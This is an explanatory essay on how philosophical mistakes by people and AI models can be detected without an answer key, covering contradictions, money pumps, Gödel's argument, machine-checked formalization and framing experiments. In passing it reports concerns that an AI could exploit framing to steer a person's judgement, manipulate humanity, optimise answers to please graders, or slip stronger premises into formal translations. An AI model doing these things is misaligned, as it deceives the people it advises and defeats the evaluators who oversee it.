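# Detecting philosophical mistakes in AI and human reasoning without ground truth

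## What a philosophical mistake is and why there is no answer key

People and AI systems both make mistakes when they reason about moral and metaphysical questions, but nobody can find those mistakes by looking up the right answer. Suppose a medical researcher wants to test a new heart valve on pigs and asks a language model (an AI system trained to predict text, then to answer questions and carry out tasks) whether the experiment is morally acceptable. The model advises her to go ahead, arguing that pigs make no plans for their lives, that an animal without plans loses nothing by a painless death, and that the patients' interests therefore come first. The advice may be right. If it were wrong, how could the researcher, the model's developer or a moral philosopher tell?

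If she had asked for the correct dose of an anaesthetic, a veterinary handbook would have given the answer. That answer is *ground truth*, meaning it is known independently of the reasoning being tested and can be used to check it. No handbook does this for the ethics of killing pigs, so philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have looked for indirect signs of error. They try to prove that an adviser's claims cannot all be true together, or they change a detail of a case that should not matter and see whether the verdict changes. They also test principles against particular cases, compare reasoners who disagree, ask experts to grade arguments, and ask what caused a belief.

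### Questions that arguments can advance but not settle

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls questions like the researcher's *conceptual*, meaning that people have no realistically accessible ground truth for them and no widely accepted method of resolving them, but can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Most questions in ethics are conceptual, as are the standard questions about free will and consciousness.

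A question is not conceptual merely because nobody knows the answer. When Cooper and colleagues wrote in September 2025, nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was true. They still listed it as a clear case of a non-conceptual question, because mathematicians agreed that a proof or disproof that others could check step by step would settle it. Whether a certain chemical causes cancer is non-conceptual for a similar reason. Toxicologists know what sort of study would answer the question, though the study may be expensive. A separate requirement, that arguments make progress, excludes questions that debate cannot help answer, such as what number a long-dead stranger once had in mind.

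Many practical questions are partly conceptual and partly open to proof or measurement. Cooper and colleagues point out that in voting theory, which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question, while a proof can show whether a given list of properties is inconsistent. The pig experiment also raises both kinds of question. Physiologists can study how much pain the procedure causes and how well a pig's heart stands in for a human one, but no study will measure how much a pig's death should count against a patient's life.

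Cooper and colleagues also hold that arguments on such questions are easier to judge than conclusions, and they built their collection of expert-rated arguments on that idea. They give the example of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. It is hard to say whether utilitarianism is true, but much easier to say that an objection about infinite amounts of well-being is sensible, and that it becomes nearly irrelevant once the utilitarian restricts the theory to finite cases. As evidence, they cite the fact that few of the big debates in philosophy have ever ended, though both sides often agree on which arguments are important.

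### Four kinds of mistake

The most obvious kind of mistake in an argument is a faulty inference. Suppose the model had reasoned that every being able to give consent has rights, that pigs cannot give consent, and that pigs therefore have no rights. The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise does not rule out that other beings have rights too. The same reasoning would imply that infants have no rights. A reader can find this mistake without having a view on whether pigs have rights. But finding it does not show that the conclusion is false, since pigs might lack rights for a reason the model never gave.

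Sensitivity to something irrelevant is harder to see. The model might approve the experiment when the question mentions the patients first and condemn it when the same facts are given with the pigs first. Each answer could seem reasonable by itself, and the mistake is visible only when someone compares them. Human judges have the same weakness, and AI systems could exploit it. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith imagines an AI that wants a person's guidance and can predict how the person's answer will change with the way it presents the question. Carlsmith works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes the essay in a personal capacity.

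An argument can also overlook a consideration that would have changed its conclusion. The model's argument leaves out the possibility that the researcher could learn as much from the hearts of pigs already killed at a slaughterhouse. Every step in the argument may be valid, and the model may give the same advice however the question is worded. A critic can notice the gap only if they already have the missing consideration in mind, and sometimes nobody does. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, has written for years about the philosophical competence of AI. In the discussion below his essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he argues that a model might fail on entire classes of philosophical problem, and that nobody would test for the failure because nobody had yet realised the problems existed.

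Reasoning can also go wrong by starting from a false premise. The advice to the researcher assumes that death harms only a being with plans. If that assumption and the facts about pigs are granted, the rest of the argument follows, and the model can answer each objection by returning to the same premise. If the premise is false, this consistent reasoning leads to bad advice. Writing as Bentham's Bulldog in *Can AI do philosophy?*, Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, warns more generally that careful reflection may make a reasoner's beliefs consistent but still leave the reasoner in error if the starting points were wrong.

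### What an answer could be wrong about

Calling a starting point false is difficult because philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have objective answers. If they do, a mistake is a false belief or a reasoning step that gives a belief no good support, and the advice about the pigs could be wrong even if every human agreed with it after unlimited thought. If they don't, we need some other standard for what counts as a mistake.

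Carlsmith's standard is the kind of philosophy that humans "would endorse on reflection". He calls it human-like philosophy rather than "correct" philosophy because he wants to leave open whether there is a single correct way to do it. His example is experiments on pigs. People's moral concepts developed around familiar cases, somebody has to extend them to unfamiliar ones, and there may be more than one right way to do so. People may still care that an AI extends those concepts in a way they would recognise as their own, even though they could not describe it. By this standard, the model's advice is mistaken if it departs from what we would accept after reflecting.

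It is also unclear who "we" are. Carlsmith grants that different people might endorse different ways of reasoning even after reflection, and he compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should do to the question of whose goals it should serve. If so, the same advice could be a mistake by one community's standard but not by another's.

Adelstein's essay replies to views of this general type, though it does not name Carlsmith. Philosophers disagree about whether one moment is objectively present and time really passes (the A-theory of time), or whether events are merely earlier or later than one another and "now" works much as "here" does (the B-theory). Human attitudes do not determine which side is right, or whether God exists. Adelstein adds that if attitudes did fix the moral truth, an AI's task would be easier, because we can verify what people would care about in given circumstances.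 And the claim that attitudes fix the moral truth cannot itself be verified, so anyone who claims to know it already accepts that some knowledge cannot be checked.

The point about time and God seems right, and Carlsmith could accept most of it. Ethics is his clearest case, and beyond it he claims only that some questions may work the same way, such as whether an old concept still applies once science has changed its picture of the world. The point about verification is weaker. Nobody has done the reflection that would reveal what people would ultimately care about, and nobody knows when such reflection would be complete. So even if moral answers depend on idealised attitudes, those answers are not realistically accessible, and the questions remain conceptual in Cooper and colleagues' sense.

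How much the dispute matters depends on the kind of mistake. An invalid inference is a mistake on either view. So is letting the order of two sentences decide whether the pigs die, since hardly anyone would endorse that on reflection. Overlooking a consideration is also a mistake on either view if it would have changed the verdict. The views disagree about starting points. If moral truth is objective, a person can reflect perfectly and still be wrong. But if it consists in what that person would endorse on reflection, a starting point that survives all reflection cannot be false for them.

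A commenter on Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) goes further than Carlsmith and suspects that there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. The commenter still thinks some philosophy is good in the way that an algorithm for training neural networks can be good, because it solves more of the problems people care about, even though no algorithm is best for all of them. Wei Dai replied that he had considered this possibility too. Developers must train their models without knowing who is right. According to the newsletter post *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, Anthropic allows that its model Claude might one day discover a "true, universal ethics", or might instead find only a "privileged basin of consensus" among human moral traditions.

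### Why good philosophy is hard to recognise

On any of these views somebody still has to tell good reasoning from bad, and Wei Dai doubts that people can do it reliably. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) he compares philosophy with the hands drawn by image generators of the time, which often had four or six fingers. Anyone can see that such a hand is wrong, so developers could quickly tell whether a fix had worked, and they could photograph more hands if they needed more examples. Philosophy shares several features that made hands difficult, such as the scarcity of good examples in the training data. But it lacks these advantages, because good new philosophy is slow to produce and nobody can easily see whether a model has improved. Almost nobody trusted AI to do philosophy in early 2024, but he warns in the comments that a model that only appeared to have improved could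 win undeserved trust, and that it might be hard to talk people out of it.

He had given a more basic reason five years earlier. In mathematics a proof ends the debate, perhaps after a round or two of finding and repairing gaps. In philosophy there may be no number of rounds that is always enough. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compares philosophy to an imaginary computer that can change what it has already printed. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and the final printout is correct. But someone watching the printout can't know whether the latest change was the last. Likewise, an answer that philosophers have agreed on for a century might be final or temporary.

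In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Thane Ruthenis argues that the problem is a lack of definitions precise enough to show whether an attempt at philosophy has succeeded or failed. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Because metals gain weight when they burn, phlogiston needed negative mass in metals but positive mass in some other materials. Chemists could detect this inconsistency with a pair of scales, but no instrument can test the claim that death harms only beings with plans.

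Although Carlsmith is more optimistic than Wei Dai about the available tools, he sees the same gap when he compares philosophy with forecasting. Nobody in 2025 could grade a forecast about 2027, but the evidence would come, and in the meantime people could test a forecaster's reasoning by grading shorter-range or older predictions. Carlsmith writes that ethics never gets this kind of empirical feedback. Historians can record how moral opinion changed and where it settled, but not whether it settled on the right answer. Wei Dai, commenting in January 2026 on a copy of *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, thought that even this understated the problem. He doubted that any existing or foreseeable tool would make up for human feedback that is slow, costly and without trustworthy grounding, and he expected human graders to become unsafe to rely on once a superhuman system was optimising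 its answers to please them.

Adelstein is hopeful because he thinks good philosophy is easier to recognise than to do. A reader can tell that Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher, was doing very good work without being able to match him. If this holds in general, philosophers could grade models that are somewhat better at philosophy than they are, those models could grade their successors, and so on. Adelstein concedes that this process might have more than one possible outcome, since the ideal follower of Kant may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. This concession weakens his case considerably. Readers recognise Parfit's skill, and philosophers who reject his conclusions can recognise it too. The example fits the claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, but it is much less helpful for working out which conclusion is true.

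Another objection denies that philosophy is special. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is a science in the way that mathematics is, and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. If he is right, an AI that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, and methods that expose errors in those sciences should also work in philosophy. The post tentatively favors Wei Dai's view. The comparison with mathematics is weak in one respect, because mathematicians mostly share their axioms while moral philosophers dispute theirs.

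### How much the mistakes could matter

Both Wei Dai and Carlsmith think philosophical errors could have very long-lasting effects. Wei Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) holds that a good long-term future depends on right answers to many hard questions, and he expects a powerful AI with wrong philosophical ideas to waste most of the future's potential. He allows that humanity might get lucky and find that a fairly good future demands less. Carlsmith's leading example is manipulation. Advanced AI systems may become able to predict and steer people's reactions to a degree that no parent or advertiser could, but people only roughly understand where legitimate influence ends. Systems that drew that line in the wrong place could manipulate humanity systematically, which Carlsmith would consider a catastrophe of the gravest kind.

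Carlsmith also limits the claim. People constantly get philosophical questions wrong, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a remark was dishonest, and they usually manage anyway. Such errors can be harmful, but they do permanent damage only if they commit civilisation to a path it cannot leave. People don't need subtle philosophy to condemn most of the worst things an AI might do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives. Carlsmith thinks it is enough to take the next few steps well, without answering all the hard questions now.

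### Reading an imperfect check

A check that is sometimes wrong can still be informative, and Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, shows by how much. Suppose that half of a model's arguments contain a mistake. Suppose too that some check flags 60% of the mistaken arguments and also, wrongly, 20% of the sound ones. Among 200 arguments, 100 are mistaken and 100 are sound. The check flags 60 of the former and 20 of the latter, which makes 80 flags, so a flagged argument is 60/80 = 75% likely to be mistaken. In symbols:

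$$P(\text{mistaken}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.6\times 0.5}{0.6\times 0.5+0.2\times 0.5}=0.75$$

The other 120 arguments pass, and 40 of them are mistaken, so an argument that passes still has a 33% chance of containing a mistake. A flag raises the probability of a mistake from 50% to 75%, while a pass lowers it only to 33%.

These results depend on how common mistakes were among the arguments. If only 10% of the 200 arguments were mistaken, the same check would flag 12 mistaken arguments and 36 sound ones, so three in four flags would be false alarms. A second check with the same rates can help a great deal if its failures are unrelated to those of the first. If half the arguments were mistaken, as before, an argument flagged by both checks would have a 90% chance of being mistaken. If the second check goes wrong on exactly the same arguments as the first, its flags add no information.

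The 60% and 20% rates are hard to measure on conceptual questions, because doing so requires arguments whose faults someone already knows. A single rate also may not show which kinds of mistake the check misses. Suppose that 60 of the 100 mistaken arguments contain a faulty inference and the other 40 have a false premise, and that the check catches every faulty inference but no false premises. It would still flag 60% of the mistaken arguments, but it would never flag the advice about the pigs if its premise about death is false.

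## Contradictions found by proof

A false premise can pass every check on its own argument and still be found by comparing it with the reasoner's other beliefs. The model that approved the pig experiment assumed that death harms only beings with plans. Suppose it also accepts that newborns make no plans and that a painless death harms a newborn. These three claims cannot all be true, so the model has made a mistake somewhere, and we can tell this without knowing what makes death bad.

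The contradiction does not identify the mistake. A philosopher might give up the premise about plans, deny that a painless death harms newborns, or argue that newborns do plan in some rudimentary way. But the proof does fix a *minimum error rate*, the smallest share of the claims that must be wrong wherever the truth lies. Here it is one in three. The proof also limits how confident anyone can reasonably be. If claims $p_1$ to $p_n$ cannot all be true, the probabilities of their being false must add up to at least 1:

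$$P(\neg p_1)+\dots+P(\neg p_n)\ge 1$$

Someone who is 95% sure of each of the three claims has doubts that add up to only 15%. Since the claims cannot all be true, those doubts must add up to at least 100% to be consistent.

### A paradox about adding people

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, and philosophers have found some of the best-known contradictions in ethics there. One example uses three worlds and a welfare scale on which zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. World A has 1 million people at 100. World A+ has those same people at 101 and another million at 10. World B has 2 million people at 60.

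A seems worse than A+, because everyone in A is better off in A+ and the extra people have lives worth living. A+ seems worse than B, which has the same number of people, more total welfare (120 million against 111 million) and perfect equality. Together with *transitivity* (if x is worse than y and y is worse than z, then x is worse than z), these judgments imply that A is worse than B.

Many people could accept that, since 60 is still a good life, but the same steps apply to B. Raising everyone in B by 1%, adding 2 million people at a tenth of B's level, and then giving everyone 60% of B's level results in 4 million people at 36. Ten rounds from A lead to about a billion people at 0.6, and twenty rounds to about a trillion at 0.004. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the *repugnant conclusion*. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues,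 2021) repeats his formulation that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

Anyone who denies the repugnant conclusion must therefore reject a premise. The main views differ over which one:

| What counts | Ranking, best first | What the view gives up |
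|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | B, A+, A | The denial of the repugnant conclusion |
| Average welfare | A, B, A+ | A+ is better than A |
| Total welfare, after subtracting 30 from each life | A, B, A+ | A+ is better than A |
| Lives above 80 first, however many lie below | A+, A, B | B is better than A+ |
| Only people who exist in both of the worlds compared | No ranking: A+ beats A, B beats A+, A beats B | Transitivity |

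Each of these views has implications that are hard to accept. Suppose we could add to A either a million people at 10 or 100,000 people at −50, whose lives are worse than no life at all. The first addition lowers average welfare to 55 and the second only to about 86, so on the average view it is better to add the miserable people. The same is true on the view that subtracts 30 from each life. On the view that gives priority to lives above 80, one person at 81 is better than a trillion people at 79. Some philosophers would rather accept the repugnant conclusion than these implications, and *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) cites Mackie, Hare, Tännsjö and Ryberg among them.

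Arrhenius (2000) gave strong reason to doubt that a cleverer theory could avoid all these problems. In his doctoral thesis, he listed conditions that seem hard to deny and proved that no theory of population ethics meets them all. His later work contains six such theorems. All six use Egalitarian Dominance, the condition that if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, then the first is better. Some also use Weak Non-Sadism, the condition that there is some number of terrible lives whose addition is no better than adding any number of lives worth living. Both conditions are much weaker than the premises about A+ and B. According to the table of conditions in *Reconstructing Arrhenius*, only two of the six theorems need the premise that implies A+ is better than A, so a defender of average welfare who rejects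 that premise must still answer the other four.

A theorem also rests on background assumptions that are easier to overlook. *An impossibility theorem in population axiology with weak ordering assumptions* identifies one that earlier paradoxes used without anyone formally noticing: for any population with very low welfare, a larger one with the same welfare is possible. In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, Thornley examines the assumption that a finite number of slight steps leads from any welfare level to any other. Someone who denies it can rank excellent lives above any number of mediocre ones and still meet every compelling condition in Arrhenius's theorems. Thornley responds by proving versions of the theorems that don't need the assumption. These versions concern gambles over populations, and any real choice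 that affects who will exist is such a gamble, because it has some chance of producing each of several populations.

Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and demographers signed the statement by Zuber and colleagues, which holds that avoiding the repugnant conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics. They agreed for different reasons. Some think the conclusion is true, and others are unsure. Spears and Budolfson report in *Repugnant conclusions* that one signatory, the economist Ng, proved in 1989 that any plausible ranking must imply the conclusion or violate one of two conditions close to the premises about A+ and B. The experts largely know what the options are, but they still disagree about which to take, even with such proofs.

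### Preferences that go in a circle

Someone who holds the last view in the table prefers A+ to A, B to A+ and A to B. Many philosophers consider such a cycle irrational whatever it is about, and their best-known argument is the *money pump*. Gustafsson (2022) opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a corrupt dean and a professor who has three possible contracts. She prefers contract 1 to contract 2, contract 2 to contract 3, and contract 3 to contract 1. She holds contract 1 and pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap it for contract 3. She then pays another $20 to swap contract 3 for contract 2, and another $20 to get contract 1 back. She is now $60 poorer and has the contract she started with, and the dean can offer her the same swaps again.

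The obvious objection is that she would foresee this. If she knows the three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the last one. Once she held contract 2, she would pay to return to contract 1, so trading contract 3 for contract 2 would leave her with contract 1, which she likes less than contract 3. She therefore buys contract 3 and refuses the next offer, having paid only once, for a contract she wanted.

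That defence fails if the dean keeps making offers after she refuses, as *Money Pump with Foresight* shows. Suppose the dean will make exactly three offers, each time of the contract she prefers to the one she holds. In the last round she will pay to swap, whatever she is holding. In the second round, if she still holds contract 1, she will end with contract 3 if she refuses and contract 2 if she accepts. She prefers contract 2, so she pays. The same reasoning applies to the other contracts, so in the first round she knows that two more swaps will follow. Refusing now leads to contract 2 and accepting leads back to contract 1. She prefers contract 1, so she pays. She ends with the contract she started with and has lost $60, even though she foresaw every step.

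Critics then objected to the backward reasoning itself, because it assumes that the professor would choose rationally, and would continue to trust herself to do so, even at points she could reach only by having acted irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, respond with decision problems in which backward reasoning always recommends a move that ends the problem.

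In one possible version, the dean offers to let her keep contract 1 for good if she pays $20 now. If she refuses, he will offer contract 2 as a final settlement, and if she refuses that, she may choose freely between contracts 3 and 1. She would take contract 3 at that last choice, and because she prefers contract 2 to contract 3, she would accept contract 2 when he offered it. But she prefers contract 1 minus $20 to contract 2, so she pays at the start for a contract she could have kept for nothing. Suppose it had been rational to refuse the first offer. Then refusing would have given her no reason to lose trust in herself, and she would have gone on to take contract 2, which is worse than paying. So refusing was not rational, and the argument never relies on how she would behave after an irrational choice.

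*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a LessWrong forum post, raises a different complaint. It questions whether arguments with such unrealistic assumptions can show what is wrong with cyclic preferences, though it does not defend those preferences. A professor who remembered the earlier swaps could save money by declining to buy back contract 1. But she would then be turning down a contract she claims to prefer, at a price she claims is worth paying, so she escapes the pump only by not acting on her cyclic preferences.

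A bigger limitation is that the money pump is about which preferences are sensible, while the population paradox is about which worlds are better, and nobody can trade whole worlds. A philosopher who thinks "better than" can be cyclic could agree that acting on a cycle loses money and still hold that the cycle exists. For a human or AI adviser, that loss is reason enough to look for cycles. A researcher can look for them in a language model by asking it to choose between the two options in every possible pair.

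### The impossible property in Gödel's proof

In 2013 a computer program found a contradiction in the logician Kurt Gödel's ontological argument, an attempt to prove God's existence by reasoning alone. Philosophers had missed it for about four decades. Benzmüller and Scott (2025) recall in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* that Gödel, who had worked on the argument for many years, gave Dana Scott a brief sketch of it in confidence in 1970. Scott presented a slightly modified version in a seminar, and word spread quickly. Gödel's own manuscript, also dated 1970, was later found among his papers.

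The program was Leo-II, an automated theorem prover, which searches for proofs from whatever axioms its users supply. Its users gave it Gödel's axioms and definitions in formal notation. Leo-II works in ordinary higher-order logic, which can generalise about properties as well as things but has no symbol for necessity. They therefore translated "necessarily p" as "p is true in every world that is possible from this one". Gödel's basic notion is that of a *positive* property, which he leaves undefined, and a God-like being is one that has all the positive properties. The contradiction needs only these assumptions:

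- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
- An *essence* of a thing is a property that necessarily implies every property the thing has.
- A thing has *necessary existence* if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it.
- Necessary existence is positive.

Leo-II tried the property of being different from oneself. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, call this "blind-guessing" because the program substituted the property without first matching it to anything in the formulas. Since nothing is different from itself, it is trivially true that anything with this property would have every other property too, just as it is trivially true that everyone in an empty room is asleep. Being different from oneself is therefore an essence of everything under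 Gödel's definition. A thing has necessary existence only if each of its essences must belong to something. This essence cannot belong to anything, so nothing can have necessary existence.

But necessary existence is positive by assumption. Since nothing can have it, it trivially implies every property, including being different from oneself. Being different from oneself must then be positive. Being identical to oneself is also positive, because every property implies it. So a property and its negation are both positive, and the axioms contradict each other.

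Scott's version avoids the contradiction because he added a clause to the definition of essence requiring that a thing have the property. Nothing is different from itself, so being different from itself can no longer be anything's essence. Benzmüller and Scott then ran a program that looks for models, which are small imaginary universes where a set of axioms is true. It found one with a single possible world and a single God-like being, which shows that Gödel's axioms are consistent once the definition contains Scott's clause.

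Scott had thought the clause natural and did not know that it prevented a contradiction. Gödel had included the same clause in earlier notes, so he may have left it out in 1970 by mistake. The philosopher Robert Adams had remarked that an impossible property would be an essence of everything, but he did not point out the inconsistency. When Timothy Chow called the flaw a minor, fixable bug, Benzmüller (2022) replied in the mailing-list thread *Odifreddi* that as far as he knew nobody had found it before Leo-II. They could both be right, since the repair takes only one clause, but many people had written commentaries on the argument without noticing that it was needed. In 2016, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo reported in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that understanding and verifying Leo-II's refutation had taken a lot of time.

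### An old paradox returns in the theory of abstract objects

A few years later, computer-assisted work exposed a contradiction in a much larger theory, the philosopher Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects. The theory distinguishes two ways of having a property. Sherlock Holmes *encodes* being a detective because that is part of what defines him, but he does not *exemplify* it because he never investigated a real case. One of the theory's axioms is that, for any condition on properties, some abstract object encodes exactly the properties that meet it.

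That permissiveness can lead to a contradiction. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and let x be the abstract object that encodes only K. If x exemplifies K, then x encodes a property that it does not exemplify. K is the only property x encodes, so x does not exemplify K. If x does not exemplify K, then x encodes a property that it does not exemplify, namely K, so x exemplifies K.

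Zalta knew of this paradox and had banned expressions like the one that defines K. Daniel Kirchner found a way around the ban while representing the theory in Isabelle, a *proof assistant* in which a person writes out a proof and the computer checks each step. The rules allowed phrases of the form "the x such that...", and one could hide the forbidden kind of formula inside such a phrase. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2020), in *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory*, describe the result as a new and important paradox. The revised theory allows the expressions that were banned but no longer assumes that each of them picks out a property, and the paradoxical ones pick out nothing.

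Zalta helped write up the contradiction in his own theory and revised the theory in response. An objection to a starting point, such as the premise that death harms only beings with plans, would be unlikely to have such a quick effect.

### Language models as translators

In all this work, experts translated the philosophy into logic by hand, which is slow. Language models have begun to help. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to translate his earlier study with Scott from Isabelle into Lean, another proof assistant. He did not have to trust the model, because Lean checked every proof and a separate program compared 548 statements in the two versions and found them identical. When he deliberately altered the Lean text, the program caught changes as small as a moved bracket.

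The tools used for checking can also have faults. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), a companion study, used a detector built with Claude's help to look for terms that don't belong to the logic of the original argument. The detector needed several corrections, five of them prompted by an outside reader's reviews, and some corrections changed its results.

Benzmüller had a formal original to compare with, but an argument in ordinary English has none, so a model that translates it could slip in a stronger premise that makes the proof work. One set-up in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) separates translation from proof. The model first turns the premises and conclusion into Lean statements, then must find a proof without changing them. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach to arguments from debates. A model lists the premises,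 supplies the unstated ones and draws the conclusion. Separate checks then test whether the reconstructed argument is valid and whether it is faithful to the original.

Faithful translation is the hard part, even in mathematics. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that Lean experts quickly found mistakes in the translation. The proofs were machine-checked, but that doesn't help when the statement proved is the wrong one. Mathematicians tend to agree on what a textbook theorem means, whereas philosophers often disagree about what a premise means, and that meaning may be what the argument is about.

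### What a translation can add or hide

*Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (Nakamura 2026) shows how useful a formal translation can be and how much depends on it. Spinoza claimed that no two substances share an attribute. Jonathan Bennett objected in 1984 that Spinoza's argument shows at most that no two substances can share *all* their attributes. Michael Della Rocca replied that the full claim follows from the principle that everything has a sufficient reason, because only a difference in attributes could explain why two substances are distinct.

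Nakamura wrote this into Lean as the axiom that distinct substances differ in at least one attribute. Lean verified a six-line proof of the weaker claim. To show that the stronger one does not follow, Nakamura built a four-element model in which the axioms hold and two distinct substances share an attribute. For example, if one substance had both thought and extension and another had only thought, they would differ in one attribute and share the other.

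The result clearly holds for Nakamura's axioms, but whether it holds for Spinoza's claim depends on the translation. Spinoza writes in Latin of the same "nature or attribute", and Nakamura takes the two words to name one thing. If they name two, the result covers only half of the claim. The model also does not distinguish attributes from the passing states of substances, so it cannot satisfy all of the auxiliary axioms linking how a thing exists to how it is conceived, which Nakamura lists alongside Spinoza's stated axioms. Nakamura expects a more faithful model to give the same result but has not built one.

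A translation can also make a claim trivial. Nakamura considers a bolder version of the principle, on which any two distinct things differ in some property. Lean can prove this seemingly substantive metaphysical claim without any premises, because "being identical to this very thing" counts as a property. Translation can add hidden assumptions too, and these can be just as hard to spot. Benzmüller found that the contradiction in Gödel's axioms requires at least one possible world to exist. Isabelle builds that assumption in, while in Lean he had to state it. The assumption is harmless here because hardly anyone doubts it, but other hidden assumptions may not be.

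### Consistent errors and real conflicts

An argument can be translated perfectly into a consistent theory that is still false. Scott's repaired axioms imply that everything true is necessarily true, so nothing could have gone differently. Most philosophers treat this as a reason to reject or amend the axioms, though Benzmüller and Scott suggest that Gödel may have welcomed it. Benzmüller's collection also contains a version of the argument that reverses the assumptions about positive properties and proves, by the same reasoning, that a being with all the *non*-positive properties necessarily exists. Gödel's original assumptions rule out such a being. At most one of these two sets of axioms can be true, and searching for contradictions within each set won't reveal which.

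A critic can also mistake an accurate report of a hard situation for a contradiction. Suppose a doctor has promised to help two patients at the same hour, and an adviser tells her that she ought to treat the first and ought to treat the second. She cannot do both. To derive a contradiction from this advice, the critic needs two further principles: that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that if someone ought to do something, they can do it. Philosophers who believe in real moral dilemmas reject at least one of these principles. Bernard Williams rejected the first. On such a view, the advice is correct, and the doctor will wrong one of the patients whatever she does.

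Incomparable options cause a similar problem. An adviser might say that neither medicine nor music would be the better career for a certain student, and say the same after $100 a year is added to the doctor's salary. If "neither is better" means that the two careers are exactly equal, the adviser has made a mistake, because the raise should make medicine the better choice. If it means that no common scale measures them, the two answers are consistent. Someone could likewise hold that A and A+ are incomparable, which would block the first step of the argument from A to B. A critic has to find out which meaning the adviser intended before counting such answers as errors.

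## Experiments on people: judgements that change when nothing relevant does

A critic can avoid some disputes about what an adviser meant by asking the same question twice. In an *invariance test*, the critic changes only details of a case that should not matter and checks whether the answer changes. If the model's verdict on the pig experiment depends on whether the question mentions the patients or the pigs first, one of its answers is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

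People are harder to test than a model that can see each version of a case in a new conversation, because someone who has just answered a question tends to recognise it and repeat the answer. Experimenters therefore usually divide people at random into two groups and give each group one version. If the groups are large, their moral views should be about the same on average, so a big difference in their answers probably comes from the change in the case. The drawback is that each person sees only one version, so nobody contradicts themselves. The experimenters can learn how often the groups must have gone wrong, but they can't tell which people made the mistakes.

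### How many answers must be wrong

Suppose that a share $p_1$ of one group says "yes" to a case, and a share $p_2$ of an equally large group says "yes" to an equivalent version. If "yes" is right, the groups' error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ are $1-p_1$ and $1-p_2$. If "no" is right, they are $p_1$ and $p_2$. Either way, the error rates differ by exactly the gap between $p_1$ and $p_2$. No error rate can be below zero, so the higher one must be at least as large as the gap, and the average must be at least half as large:

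$$\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}=\min(e_1,e_2)+\frac{|p_1-p_2|}{2}\ \ge\ \frac{|p_1-p_2|}{2}$$

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, used a story from a 1973 book by J. J. C. Smart and Bernard Williams, in which a traveller reaches a South American town where soldiers are about to execute twenty captives. The captain offers to release the others if the traveller shoots one. Some participants read that they were the traveller, and others that the traveller was a man called Jim. Everyone then said whether the traveller was morally obligated to shoot. Among 62 professional philosophers, 36% of those who read about themselves said yes, compared with 9% of those who read about Jim.

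If there is no such obligation, 36% of one group and 9% of the other were wrong, which averages 22.5%. If there is one, the average error rate is 77.5%. So at least 22.5% of the answers were wrong. Nine of those percentage points reflect ordinary disagreement, which was present in both groups, and the other 13.5 are half the 27-point gap between the versions.

Tobia and colleagues also gave the story to 40 undergraduates, and they gave other philosophers a version of the *trolley problem*, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a bystander throws a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. They compared these philosophers' answers with those Nadelhoffer and Feltz had collected from undergraduates in 2008.

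| Question and group | Yes, about "you" | Yes, about Jim or John | Half the gap | Smallest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory to shoot? Philosophers | 36% | 9% | 13.5% | 22.5% |
| Obligatory to shoot? Undergraduates | 19% | 53% | 17% | 36% |
| Permissible to throw the switch? Philosophers | 89% | 64% | 12.5% | 23.5% |
| Permissible to throw the switch? Undergraduates | 65% | 90% | 12.5% | 22.5% |

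The philosophers were more willing to endorse killing when they were the ones doing it, and the undergraduates were less willing. In the shooting case, a sample with equal numbers of both would have had 27.5% saying yes about themselves and 31% about Jim, and an experimenter might have concluded that the change of person made no difference. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that individuals' judgements stay the same, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

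The samples are also small. If the 62 philosophers were split evenly between the versions, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 47 points from sampling error alone. The change of person probably did affect their answers, but the 13.5% figure is very rough.

### Professional philosophers and the order of cases

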